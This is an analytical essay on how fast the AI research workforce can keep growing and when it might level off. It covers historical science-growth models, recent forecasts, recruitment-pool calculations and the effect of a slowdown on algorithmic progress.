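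Price therefore expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as it neared a ceiling. He thought the slowdown had begun around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, where the numbers of scientists and papers were falling further behind the old trend.

He also thought that money would run out before people did. In his scheme, the number of good scientists rises with the square root of the total number of scientists, and the cost of research rises with the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. The cost rule has not held up. According to *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994), US federal research funding doubled after inflation between 1970 and 1994, and so did the number of academic researchers. Under the rule, funding would have quadrupled.

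### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The usual equation for an S-shaped curve is the logistic:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the number of scientists at time t, M is the ceiling on that number, t₀ is the date when X reaches half of M, and α is the initial growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is α × (1 − X/M), so it is 99% of α when X is 1% of M, and half of α when X is half of M.

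The table shows a field that starts with 1,000 researchers and at first grows by 23% a year, under two ceilings, one ten times as high as the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,770 | 2,810 | 2,820 |
| 10 | 7,410 | 7,870 | 7,930 |
| 15 | 18,400 | 21,800 | 22,300 |
| 20 | 38,800 | 59,200 | 62,800 |
| 30 | 83,400 | 333,000 | 498,000 |

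After ten years the two fields differ by about 6%, far less than the error in any existing count of AI researchers. After 30 years one is four times as large as the other. A logistic curve fitted to the first decade could therefore give almost any ceiling, depending mostly on small errors in the data. The curve becomes informative only when growth has clearly slowed, when a forecast is less useful.

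Price calculated that the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. On a logistic curve, a field takes that long to grow from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, and as long again to reach 90%. Science, with a doubling time of 10 to 15 years, would need 30 to 45 years for the first stage, which Price thought began in 1950. Zeki Data found that research staff at ten leading companies grew 23% a year, a rate that doubles staff every 3.3 years. At that rate, AI would complete the first stage in little more than a decade. A field that doubled every year would do so in about three years.

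Many fields do not follow the logistic curve. *Revisiting De Solla Price* (Teli and Dutta, 2020) collected 198 studies of how the literature of different subjects grew. About 35% reported exponential growth, 15% logistic growth and 31% no definite pattern. Price himself expected some curves to swing up and down near the ceiling, and others to start a new climb when conditions changed. The logistic equation was also "found wanting" in early twentieth-century studies of whole human populations, according to *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996). So the case for an eventual ceiling is much stronger than the case for any particular path towards it.

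### What happened after 1963

David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, argued in 1994 that Price had been right and that hardly anyone had noticed. American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. On that trend they would have awarded about 10,000 a year by the mid-1990s and a million a year by 2050. Instead the number stayed near 1,000. Goodstein called this break *The Big Crunch*.

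According to *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, a chapter on the history of optics, yearly physics doctorates peaked at 1,600 at the start of the 1970s and fell to about 1,000 by the end of the decade. The chapter attributes the crisis to a shortage of jobs rather than of graduates. Government and industry had stopped creating posts at the old pace, so fewer students pursued physics doctorates, although the supply of people able to do physics had not run out.

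Goodstein's other main example is less convincing. He noted that Price's trend line for scientific journals projected a million by 2000, when only about 40,000 existed in 1994. But Price had plotted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed, while the 40,000 were journals still in print. A fairer comparison starts from the 30,000 journals in print that Price used as an example in 1965. Growth from 30,000 to 40,000 by 1994 is still only about 1% a year, so growth did slow, but much of the gap Goodstein described comes from the change of measure.

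Goodstein looked mainly at the United States. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, added doctorates from the United Kingdom, Australia, India and China. American doctorates levelled off from 1971, but China's began to climb in the 1980s, and the five-country total has doubled about every 18 years since 1961. For most countries other than the United States, Gastfriend had figures only from 1999 onward and estimated earlier years with a straight line. He also left out Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, whose growth may have been slower than China's.

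Price had expected something like this in 1965, when he wrote that developing countries might keep the world's science doubling at its usual rate after the leading countries slowed, and that no great country would then do most of it.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| US physics doctorates a year | tenfold about every 35 years, 1900–1970 | none, 1970–1994 |
| Papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* | 12% a year, 1945–1971 | 3% a year, 1971–1999 |
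| Doctorates in five countries (Gastfriend) | | doubling every 18 years since 1961 |
| Patents (Gastfriend) | | doubling every 19 years since 1961 |

Bornmann and Mutz (2015), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted publications directly and found growth of about 3% a year from 1980 to 2012. They also sorted the references cited in recent papers by the year of the cited work, and from these estimated that the literature grew by 8–9% a year from the period between the world wars to 2012. Gastfriend relies on this higher figure, which would mean that the literature doubled about every nine years with no sign of a slowdown. But researchers rarely cite very old papers, so the method misses more of the literature the further back it goes and makes growth look steeper than it was.

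The saying in Gastfriend's title is Price's, and it is a weak test of whether growth has continued. If the number of scientists doubles every D years and a scientist lives for T years after qualifying, the share of all scientists who are alive is about

1 − 2^(−T/D)

If T is 53 years, as Gastfriend assumes, the share falls only slightly as growth slows, from 91% when the number of scientists doubles every 15 years to 87% when it doubles every 18 and 83% when it doubles every 21.

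The *UNESCO Science Report* (2021) counted 8.85 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, up 13.7% in four years, or 3.3% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly puts the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year. At 3.3%, the number of researchers doubles every 21 years. Price was therefore right that his doubling times could not last, and right about several of the leading countries, but 60 years later the world total still grows about three times as fast as the population.

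### A share that cannot pass 100%

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, explains how research can outgrow the population for so long and why it must eventually stop. The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research, so

growth of researchers ≈ growth of the share + growth of the population

The share of workers who do research can rise for a long time when it starts very low. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones estimated that scientists and engineers in research and development made up roughly 0.25% of American workers in 1950 and 0.75% in 1993. The share therefore grew by about 2.6% a year, on top of population growth. Once the share stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

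Jones used this idea to break down past economic growth by source, assuming that lasting growth in income per person comes from new ideas and that the flow of ideas depends on the number of researchers. He treated rising education and the rising share of workers doing research as one-time gains spread over decades. Together they accounted for about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993, while population growth in the countries that do research accounted for less than 20%. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Jones found much the same for 1950 to 2007, attributing about a fifth of growth to education and nearly three-fifths to the rising research share.

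Jones divided it more finely in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022).

| Source of US growth in income per person since the 1950s | Percentage points a year | Can it continue indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | No |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | No |
| Better use of talent, as barriers to women and Black Americans fell | 0.3 | No |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | No |
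| Population growth | 0.3 | Only while the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

The split of past growth among its sources depends on quantities that nobody can estimate precisely, especially how much extra progress an extra researcher produces. The 2014 and 2022 versions give different shares for research, partly because the later one attributes some of the same growth to better use of talent. Official counts of researchers also leave out many people who improve products without holding a research job. In all three versions, though, most past growth came from sources that have limits.

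Even the figure in the last row of the table may fall to zero. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. In China, whose doctoral programmes are growing fastest, births fell from about 17.9 million in 2016 to 9.0 million in 2023, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. The children born in 2023 will be old enough to finish a doctorate around 2050.

Jones's limit is nevertheless a long way off for science as a whole. If the share of American workers doing research kept growing at 2.6% a year from its 1993 level, it would reach 10% after about a century and 100% after about 190 years. Growth would stop much sooner because of limits on what people will pay for and on how many are willing and able to do research, but nobody knows at what share.

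### How long AI could outgrow the rest of science

A field can grow much faster than science as a whole by taking a larger share of it, as physics did after the Second World War. The number of papers in *Physics Abstracts* grew 12% a year between 1945 and 1971, multiplying about nineteenfold, before growth fell to 3%, roughly the rate of science in general. AI is now growing in the same way, but faster.

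The time it could keep this up depends on three numbers: AI's present share of the world's researchers, the growth rate of AI research (g) and the growth rate of all research (n). The number of years until AI reaches a given share is

years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + n))

If the world total has kept growing by 3.3% a year since UNESCO's count, there are now about 11.5 million researchers. The number of AI researchers is much less certain. Zeki Data's count of 20,900 people at ten companies is certainly too low, because it leaves out universities and all other firms. CSET's figure of 519,000 AI development workers covers only the United States but includes many people who do no research. The table uses both figures and an illustrative value of 100,000 between them.

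| AI researchers today | Share of all researchers | Years to 10% and to 50%, growing 15% a year | Growing 23% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,900 | 0.2% | 37 and 52 | 23 and 32 | 6 and 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 23 and 38 | 14 and 23 | 4 and 6 |
| 519,000 | 4.5% | 7 and 22 | 5 and 14 | 1 and 4 |

On the middle row's figures, if the AI research workforce grew by 23% a year, it would include a tenth of the world's researchers by about 2040 and half by about 2050. By that point it would have about 12 million researchers, more than all fields together have now. If the whole field grew at a laboratory's pace, doubling every year, it would reach both shares before 2033.

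If AI research kept growing by 23% a year, it would need about 34% of the world's new researchers once it had 10% of all researchers. This assumes that 5% of researchers leave every year, in AI and elsewhere, so AI must recruit 28 people a year for every 100 it has, while research as a whole recruits only 8.3 for every 100. At a 30% share, AI would need every new researcher. After that, it could keep growing at the same rate only by persuading established researchers in other fields to switch, or by bringing in people who do not count as researchers.

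Software developers could supply many of those people, as they do now, and each one who moved into research would enlarge the total, so the limit is less strict than the table suggests. The American computing boom of the 1990s is also a precedent for one subject growing very large. But the number of software developers is limited too, and growth of 23% a year multiplies any number by almost eight in a decade and by more than 60 in two.

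### Talent that never reaches research

The strongest reason to think the limit is far away is that most of the world's talented people have never had a chance to do research. Fernald and Jones expected the rise of China, India and other emerging economies to allow rapid growth in the number of researchers worldwide for another few decades. Around 2018, according to UNESCO, the United States had about 4,400 researchers per million people, China about 1,300 and India about 250. If China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, reached the American level, they would add roughly 10 million researchers, more than the whole world had at the time.

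These could include many excellent scientists. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where everyone gets the same problems. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. The study leaves out children whose schools never entered them, so the waste of talent is probably larger.

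The reply is a good answer to the claim that science is about to run out of people, but a weaker one for a field growing as fast as AI. If every country had as many researchers per person as the United States, the world would have about 36 million, roughly three times the present number. Even if they all appeared tomorrow, AI growing at 23% a year would reach 10% of all researchers only six or seven years later than it otherwise would. In practice the increase would be slow. A ten-year-old in Bihar who gets a good mathematics teacher this year will not finish a doctorate until the 2040s, and India would need to train and pay professors before it could offer her a place.

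The extra people matter much more when growth is slower. At 5% a year, only a little faster than science as a whole is growing, the same threefold increase would delay the date by almost 70 years.

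## Forecasts of workforce growth and what they assume

Published forecasts of annual growth in the number of researchers range from less than 2% to 100%. The highest rates are for people who build AI, and the lowest are for a whole occupation or all of science. Few forecasters calculate where the recruits would come from.

### Growth that slows around 2030

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks growth in the AI research workforce "can easily continue to the end of the decade" and will probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. His 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, argues that each discovery in AI makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. So far the workforce has grown that way. OpenAI went from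 about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled in size, and the yearly number of machine-learning papers doubled about every two years. But a workforce that has to double every one to three years will eventually run out of people able to do the work.

Todd does not estimate the size of the talent pool, and he admits that it is hard to say who belongs to the workforce. His argument for the 2030 date is stronger for chips. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. After one more doubling, chip supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Nobody knows what share of potential researchers AI companies have already hired. The passage on researchers has hardly changed since April 2025, although the companies have hired thousands of people since then.

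The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates a leading AI company to predict when AI will take over its coding and then its research. The group expects the company's inputs to grow more slowly in future, and lists "recruiting pipelines" among the possible causes, along with chip production, investment and energy. It now projects slower growth in both computing power and human staff than it did in its earlier model. Together, these two changes account for about one year of the roughly five-year delay in its forecast date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The group does not separate the effect of staff from that of computing power. In a reply to a reader, it explained that growth in both slows over the forecast period, so no single growth rate describes its forecast.

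*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that human labour in AI development doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The research note is by Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. If growth slows at the start of 2029, the workforce at the start of 2035 would be about 14 times as large as at the start of 2026, compared with 512 times if it kept doubling. Kwa describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", and he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours.

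A shortage of candidates would more likely keep recruitment constant than cut workforce growth from 100% to 10% within a year. Suppose the workforce at the start of 2026 is one unit and 5% of researchers leave each year. For growth to drop that sharply, recruitment would have to fall by about 70%, from 4.2 units in 2028 to 1.2 units in 2029. If employers instead kept recruiting 4.2 units a year, growth would fall gradually, as the table shows, and the workforce in 2035 would be 28 times its 2026 size instead of 14 times.

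| Growth in the workforce | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's assumption | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recruitment stays at its 2028 level | 100% | 48% | 31% | 22% | 14% | 10% |

The abrupt slowdown Kwa assumes fits an industry bust better than a shortage of researchers. He probably chose it for simplicity, because his results depend much more on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks.

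All three forecasts put the slowdown around 2029 to the early 2030s, but their agreement is weak evidence because they are not independent. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Project's model, and Todd cites the same group for his forecast of computing power.

### Forecasts for companies, occupations and all of science

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a much lower estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where the world's supply of effective human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. They expect population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, to eventually limit this growth. They use 4% in every scenario for the coming decade, whether AI progress is slow or fast. The figure comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found average growth of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015.

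Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so a laboratory that buys more equipment gains effective researchers without hiring anyone. If a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $40 billion a year counted as research spending, it would count as about 67,000 effective researchers at $150,000 each, more than ten times the company's actual staff. The AI boom could therefore push growth in effective researchers above 4% even if the number of scientists hardly changed.

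MacAskill and Moorhouse did not need a precise figure for human workforce growth, because they estimate that AI research effort is multiplying 25-fold each year. That growth rate is 600 times that of a human workforce growing 4% a year. If the human workforce doubled every year, the AI growth rate would still be 24 times the human rate.

The lowest forecast comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projected in 2025 that the number of computer and information research scientists would rise by 20% between 2024 and 2034, from about 40,300 to 48,200, or 1.8% a year. The Bureau first projects employment in each industry and then estimates what share of each industry's jobs will go to each occupation, so its forecast of jobs does not depend on how many people universities train. It expected about 3,200 openings a year, of which about 800 would come from growth. The rest would replace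 people who retire or change occupation, which implies that 5–6% leave each year.

The official occupational category is too narrow to cover AI research. If research and engineering staff at the ten companies tracked by Zeki Data keep growing by 23% a year, they will number about 107,000 worldwide by mid-2034, more than twice the number the Bureau projects for the whole American occupation. Both forecasts could be right, because the Bureau counts many people who do AI research as software developers or data scientists.

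The Technology Council of Australia, an industry body, uses a much broader definition, which includes people in sales, human resources, law and governance whose work helps to build and expand AI systems. It estimated in 2024 that Australia could have up to 200,000 AI jobs by 2030, compared with about 33,000 AI workers in 2023 and 800 in 2014. This would require growth of about 29% a year, down from 51% a year between 2014 and 2023. If the United States had as many AI jobs per person as Australia would have under this forecast, it would have about 2.5 million, nearly five times CSET's estimate of its AI development workforce. The forecast is an upper limit, and the Council represents companies that want more skilled workers.

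OpenAI's reported plan to reach 8,000 staff by the end of 2026 covers only one company and one year. It implies growth of 78% from about 4,500, slower than the company's average since 2023. Denain and Hutcheson classed 7% of the company's open posts in March 2026 as research. If the 3,500 additional staff were divided the same way, only about 245 of them would do research.

| Forecast | Date | Who is counted | Growth a year | Reasoning |
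|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2026 | People doing AI research and development | 100% until 2029, then 10% | Educated guess |
| OpenAI's reported plan | 2026 | All staff of one company | 78% for one year | Company's intentions |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025, updated 2026 | People who advance AI capabilities | 26–100% until about 2030, then slower | Talent pool runs out |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Staff of the leading AI company | Falls over time | Limits on recruitment and other inputs |
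| Technology Council of Australia | 2024 | Everyone in an AI-related job in Australia | Up to 29% until 2030 | Expected demand |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | All human researchers | At most 4%, later about 1% or less | Trend since 1930, then population |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025 | US computer and information research scientists | 1.8% until 2034 | Jobs expected in each industry |

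### How very different rates can all be right

The rates in this table differ mostly because they apply to different groups. Suppose the frontier laboratories have 10,000 researchers, the whole AI field has 100,000, and the world has 10 million across all fields.

| | Now | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Rest of the AI field | 90,000 | 100,000 | 11% |
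| Rest of science | 9,900,000 | 10,280,000 | 3.8% |
| All researchers | 10,000,000 | 10,400,000 | 4% |

In this example the laboratories double, the whole AI field grows by 20%, and the world total grows by 4%. A forecaster could correctly report any of the three rates.

The rates can't stay compatible for long. If the laboratories double again in the second year, they need 20,000 more people, while a field growing at 20% gains 24,000. In the third year they need 40,000 and the field gains fewer than 29,000. Either the rest of the field would then have to shrink by about 11,000 people, or the whole field would have to grow faster than 20%. A forecast of fast growth at the laboratories therefore has implications for the rest of the field, which the AI Futures Project and Kwa do not model.

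### When the pool would run out

The formula used earlier for AI's share of the world's researchers also shows how long a fast-growing group can recruit from any pool that grows more slowly. If the group has *a* people and grows by a factor *g* each year, and the pool has *P* people and grows by a factor *p*, the group is as large as the whole pool after *t* years:

t = ln(P ÷ a) ÷ ln(g ÷ p)

If a group of 5,000 people doubles every year and a pool of 200,000 grows by 10% a year, the group would be as large as the pool after about 6.2 years, when both would have about 360,000 people. The pool starts 40 times as large, and the group gains on it by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, each year, so the time in years is ln 40 ÷ ln 1.82, or 3.69 ÷ 0.598.

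The next table starts from Zeki Data's count of 20,900 and uses Todd's range of doubling times. All the pools grow by 4% a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for all researchers. The first pool is the illustrative one from the example. The others are CSET's estimate of American AI development workers, the number of American software developers, and the figure of roughly ten million researchers worldwide from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

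| Years until the group equals the pool | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 519,000 (US AI development workers) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| 1.7 million (US software developers) | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 million (all researchers) | 9 | 20 | 32 |

The growth rate matters more than the size of the pool. If the group doubles every year, a pool 50 times as large as the smallest one lengthens the wait by only six years. If it doubles every three years instead, the wait more than triples for every pool. The 23% rate that Zeki Data measured is slightly lower than the rate in the last column and would add two to five years to the waits in that column.

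Todd's estimate of the early 2030s is therefore consistent with a workforce that doubles every year and recruits mainly from people who already build AI systems or write software. If the workforce instead doubled every three years, which is near the slow end of his range and close to what Zeki Data measured, even the smallest pool of recruits would last until the late 2030s.

Errors in the head counts also matter less when growth is fast. If the true pool is twice as large as estimated, a group that doubles every year catches up about one year later, and a group that doubles every three years catches up about three and a half years later. The same is true of the pool's growth rate. In the example with 5,000 people, the group catches up after 5.3 years if the pool does not grow and after 7.2 years if the pool grows by 20% a year. If the group doubled only every three years, it would catch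 up after 16 and 76 years, respectively.

The least certain number is the share of the pool that would ever do this work, since most software developers could not or would not do research. If only a tenth of a pool is available, a group that doubles every year would exhaust it 3.5 years sooner, and one that doubles every three years would exhaust it 12 years sooner. A tenth of CSET's 519,000 would last the ten companies only about one year at the fastest pace and five at the slowest. They could grow somewhat longer than that because they recruit worldwide and CSET counts only the United States. But with such a small pool, the growth rates in the table could not last until 2032.

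If recruits come only from the pool, growth must slow by these dates at the latest. In practice it would slow earlier, as each new recruit became harder to find and more expensive. But growth might continue past these dates if higher pay or new training routes brought in people from outside the pool.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a well-known forecast from the late 1980s, a policy office at the US National Science Foundation wrongly predicted that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2006. The office projected how many students would earn degrees in these subjects as the number of young Americans fell, and it counted any drop below the mid-1980s level as a shortage. It did not estimate how many scientists employers would want. The Cold War then ended, defence research shrank, and many new physics and mathematics PhDs struggled to find permanent jobs.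 A congressional subcommittee investigated the forecast in 1992.

Another forecast failed partly because employers adapted. In 1989 William Bowen, an economist and former president of Princeton, and Julie Ann Sosa predicted that American universities would have far too few candidates for faculty jobs in the arts and sciences from about 1997. But universities hired more part-time and temporary teachers, and many professors worked longer after 1994, when universities could no longer legally make them retire at 70.

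Official projections have also been too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of computer and information research scientists to grow by 11% between 2014 and 2024, from about 25,600 to 28,300. It grew by 57%, to about 40,300. Part of the gap may come from changes in how the Bureau classifies jobs and estimates employment, but the projection also predates most of the boom in machine learning. Forecasts that extended a boom have been no more accurate, as with the old trend in American physics doctorates.

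Both forecasts of a shortage were wrong because the forecasters projected supply in detail but treated demand, or the way employers fill posts, as fixed. Todd, by contrast, assumes that demand will grow rapidly and treats the supply of talent as fixed, although pay, training and immigration rules can all change it. Companies might therefore find more people than he expects, or they might stop wanting more before they run out, as happened in physics in the 1970s.

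It is too early to check his forecast for the 2030s. The laboratories have kept growing since he made it, but OpenAI's growth slowed to about 50% between March 2025 and early 2026, measured by staff.

Todd's earlier forecast of AI progress is a better reason to be cautious about his workforce forecast. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He now reports that AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. His workforce forecast makes an exception for AI that can do a researcher's job, so if he is also underestimating AI's progress in research, companies may stop needing more researchers before they run out of people to hire.

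## What a levelling-off would do to algorithmic progress

If growth in the research workforce falls towards that of the population, algorithmic progress will probably slow but not stop. How much it slows depends on how heavily progress relies on researchers compared with computing power, which nobody has measured well. Progress has been fast so far. The training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

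### The idea production function

Economists describe this kind of progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research inputs and from the ideas already found. Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995 for the economy as a whole. For AI, with researchers and computing power as the two inputs, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed for a given level of performance, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
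- L is the number of human researchers, and E is experimental compute, the computing power they use to test ideas.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the researchers' weight. With 1% more researchers, research effort rises by α%. With 1% more experimental compute, it rises by (1 − α)%.
- λ is the return to adding effort at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort finds ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra people and machines duplicate each other's work.
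- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A grows.
- θ is a constant that depends on the units.

The equation leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = θ × A^(−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

More researchers and more computing power raise g, while every past improvement lowers it. If g_E and g_L are the growth rates of the two inputs, g itself changes as follows:

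growth rate of g = λ × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L] − β × g

When the first term is larger, progress speeds up, which enlarges the second term until the two are equal. At that point g stays constant, at the steady-state rate

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors. A quantity that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and one that grows by 5% a year has a rate of 0.049.

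In the steady state, the growth rate of efficiency depends on how fast research inputs grow, not on the size of the workforce. A field with a million researchers and a field with a thousand approach the same percentage growth if their inputs grow equally fast, so a levelling-off slows progress even if no researcher leaves. The ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, gives the lasting effect of extra effort. If effort doubles and stays doubled, efficiency ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise be.

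Cunningham and colleagues use a version of the formula that needs fewer unknowns. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on people adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips. In that case each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Growth in effort is then the average growth of the inputs, weighted by spending:

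growth in effort = Σ (input's share of spending × input's growth rate)

If a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people and two-thirds on experimental compute, and the number of people grows at a continuous annual rate of 0.5 while compute grows at 1.2, its research effort grows at about 0.97, or 2.6-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, so they estimate the return to research at about 1. The estimate is rough, partly because they had no data on what laboratories spend on running AI models as research assistants.

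### A worked example

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include researchers in an appendix. They set α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95, and cite growth in OpenAI's staff of 1.6x a year. Suppose that experimental compute grows at 3.3x a year, the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips. Steady-state progress is then

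0.95 × (0.33 × ln 3.3 + 0.67 × ln 1.6) = 0.95 × (0.394 + 0.315) = 0.67

or about 2.0x a year. If growth in the number of researchers falls to 5% a year while experimental compute keeps growing at 3.3x, the sum is

0.95 × (0.33 × ln 3.3 + 0.67 × ln 1.05) = 0.95 × (0.394 + 0.033) = 0.41

or about 1.5x a year. On these values a levelling-off removes about 40% of the continuous growth rate.

The first result, 2.0x, is too low, which suggests something is wrong with the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress of 3x a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and 3.5x and 10x for the whole process of building a model. Only one study on their list comes close to 2.0x, finding 2.5x a year at the largest scale and 1.5x at small scale.

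Much of the gap comes from the weights. Whitfill and colleagues give researchers a weight of 0.67, which they take from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. That paper gives 0.67 to computing power and only 0.33 to researchers, so Whitfill and colleagues seem to have swapped the two. Ho and Whitfill also assume faster growth in the inputs, about 2.3x a year for OpenAI's staff and 3.7x for its computing power. The table replaces the numbers one at a time.

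| Values used | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| As in the example above | 2.0x |
| Researchers' weight lowered to 0.33 | 2.5x |
| Staff growth also raised to 2.3x | 2.8x |
| Compute growth also raised to 3.7x | 3.0x |

The last row doesn't support the model, because Ho and Whitfill chose λ/β to make the formula reproduce measured progress of 3x a year. But the table does show that the shortfall disappears when all the numbers come from the same source. If researchers' weight is 0.33 and the other values stay as in the example, a fall in researcher growth to 5% slows progress from 2.5x to 2.2x a year, a much smaller loss.

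### How soon a slowdown would show

The steady-state formula gives only the final rate. To find the path towards it, start with the extreme case in which all inputs stop growing. The growth rate of g is then −β × g, and the solution is

g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the rate when growth in inputs stops and t is the number of years since. If progress starts at 3x a year and β is 1, g after three years is 1.10 ÷ (1 + 3.30), or 0.26, which is about 1.3x a year. Efficiency would have improved 4.3-fold in those three years instead of 27-fold.

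| Years after all inputs stop growing | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 10 | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.05x |

Even ten years after the levelling-off, progress has not quite stopped. When β is 1, the same researchers with the same machines add a constant amount to efficiency each year, so the percentage gain shrinks as efficiency grows. The speed of this decline depends on β itself, whereas the steady-state formula contains only the ratio λ/β. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data are too poor to estimate the exponents separately, so the speed of the decline is less certain than its eventual result.

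A levelling-off of the workforce alone would have a milder effect on algorithmic progress. The table below follows the worked example and assumes that β is 1. Experimental compute grows at 3.3x a year, while researcher growth drops immediately from 1.6x a year to 5% a year.

| Years after hiring slows | Researchers' weight 0.67 | Researchers' weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 1 | 1.7x | 2.3x |
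| 2 | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 5 | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| How far behind the old path after 5 years | 16 months | 7 months |
| How far behind the old path after 10 years | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |

A levelling-off would not slow algorithmic progress immediately, because the laboratories would still have the same researchers. The loss builds up as the workforce falls further behind the size it would have reached. About half of the eventual fall in the growth rate appears within 10 to 14 months. This roughly agrees with Whitfill and colleagues, who estimate that the half-life of such adjustments is some months while inputs are growing fast and slightly longer in a slowdown. Slower progress also leaves more of the easier ideas unused, which offsets part of the loss.

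Real delays would be longer. Hiring would probably slow over several years. New researchers need time to learn the work before they add much, so hiring fewer of them would have little effect at first. A better training method also helps users only after someone trains and releases a model with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for lags of a few years between research effort and technological progress in general, though AI laboratories probably put ideas to use faster than most industries.

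Outsiders might also fail to notice the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2x to 37x. A fall from 2.5x to 2.2x would be far too small to detect with that method. Measurements of one narrow task, such as the time needed to match GPT-2, are more precise, but they cover only part of what laboratories do.

### How much weight researchers carry

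Estimates of the researchers' weight range from about a quarter to 0.8, and nearly all of them come from spending.

The highest estimate comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025). The paper uses α for the exponent on computing power, the reverse of the notation above, and sets it at 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for labour. The 0.8 is the share of pay in the value added by the American industry "scientific research and development services". The paper then combines the country's stock of computing power with its number of computer scientists and compares the result with papers, patents, chess programs and other measures of AI progress over five decades. The fit was fairly good, and much better than that of a model in which progress simply follows computing power.

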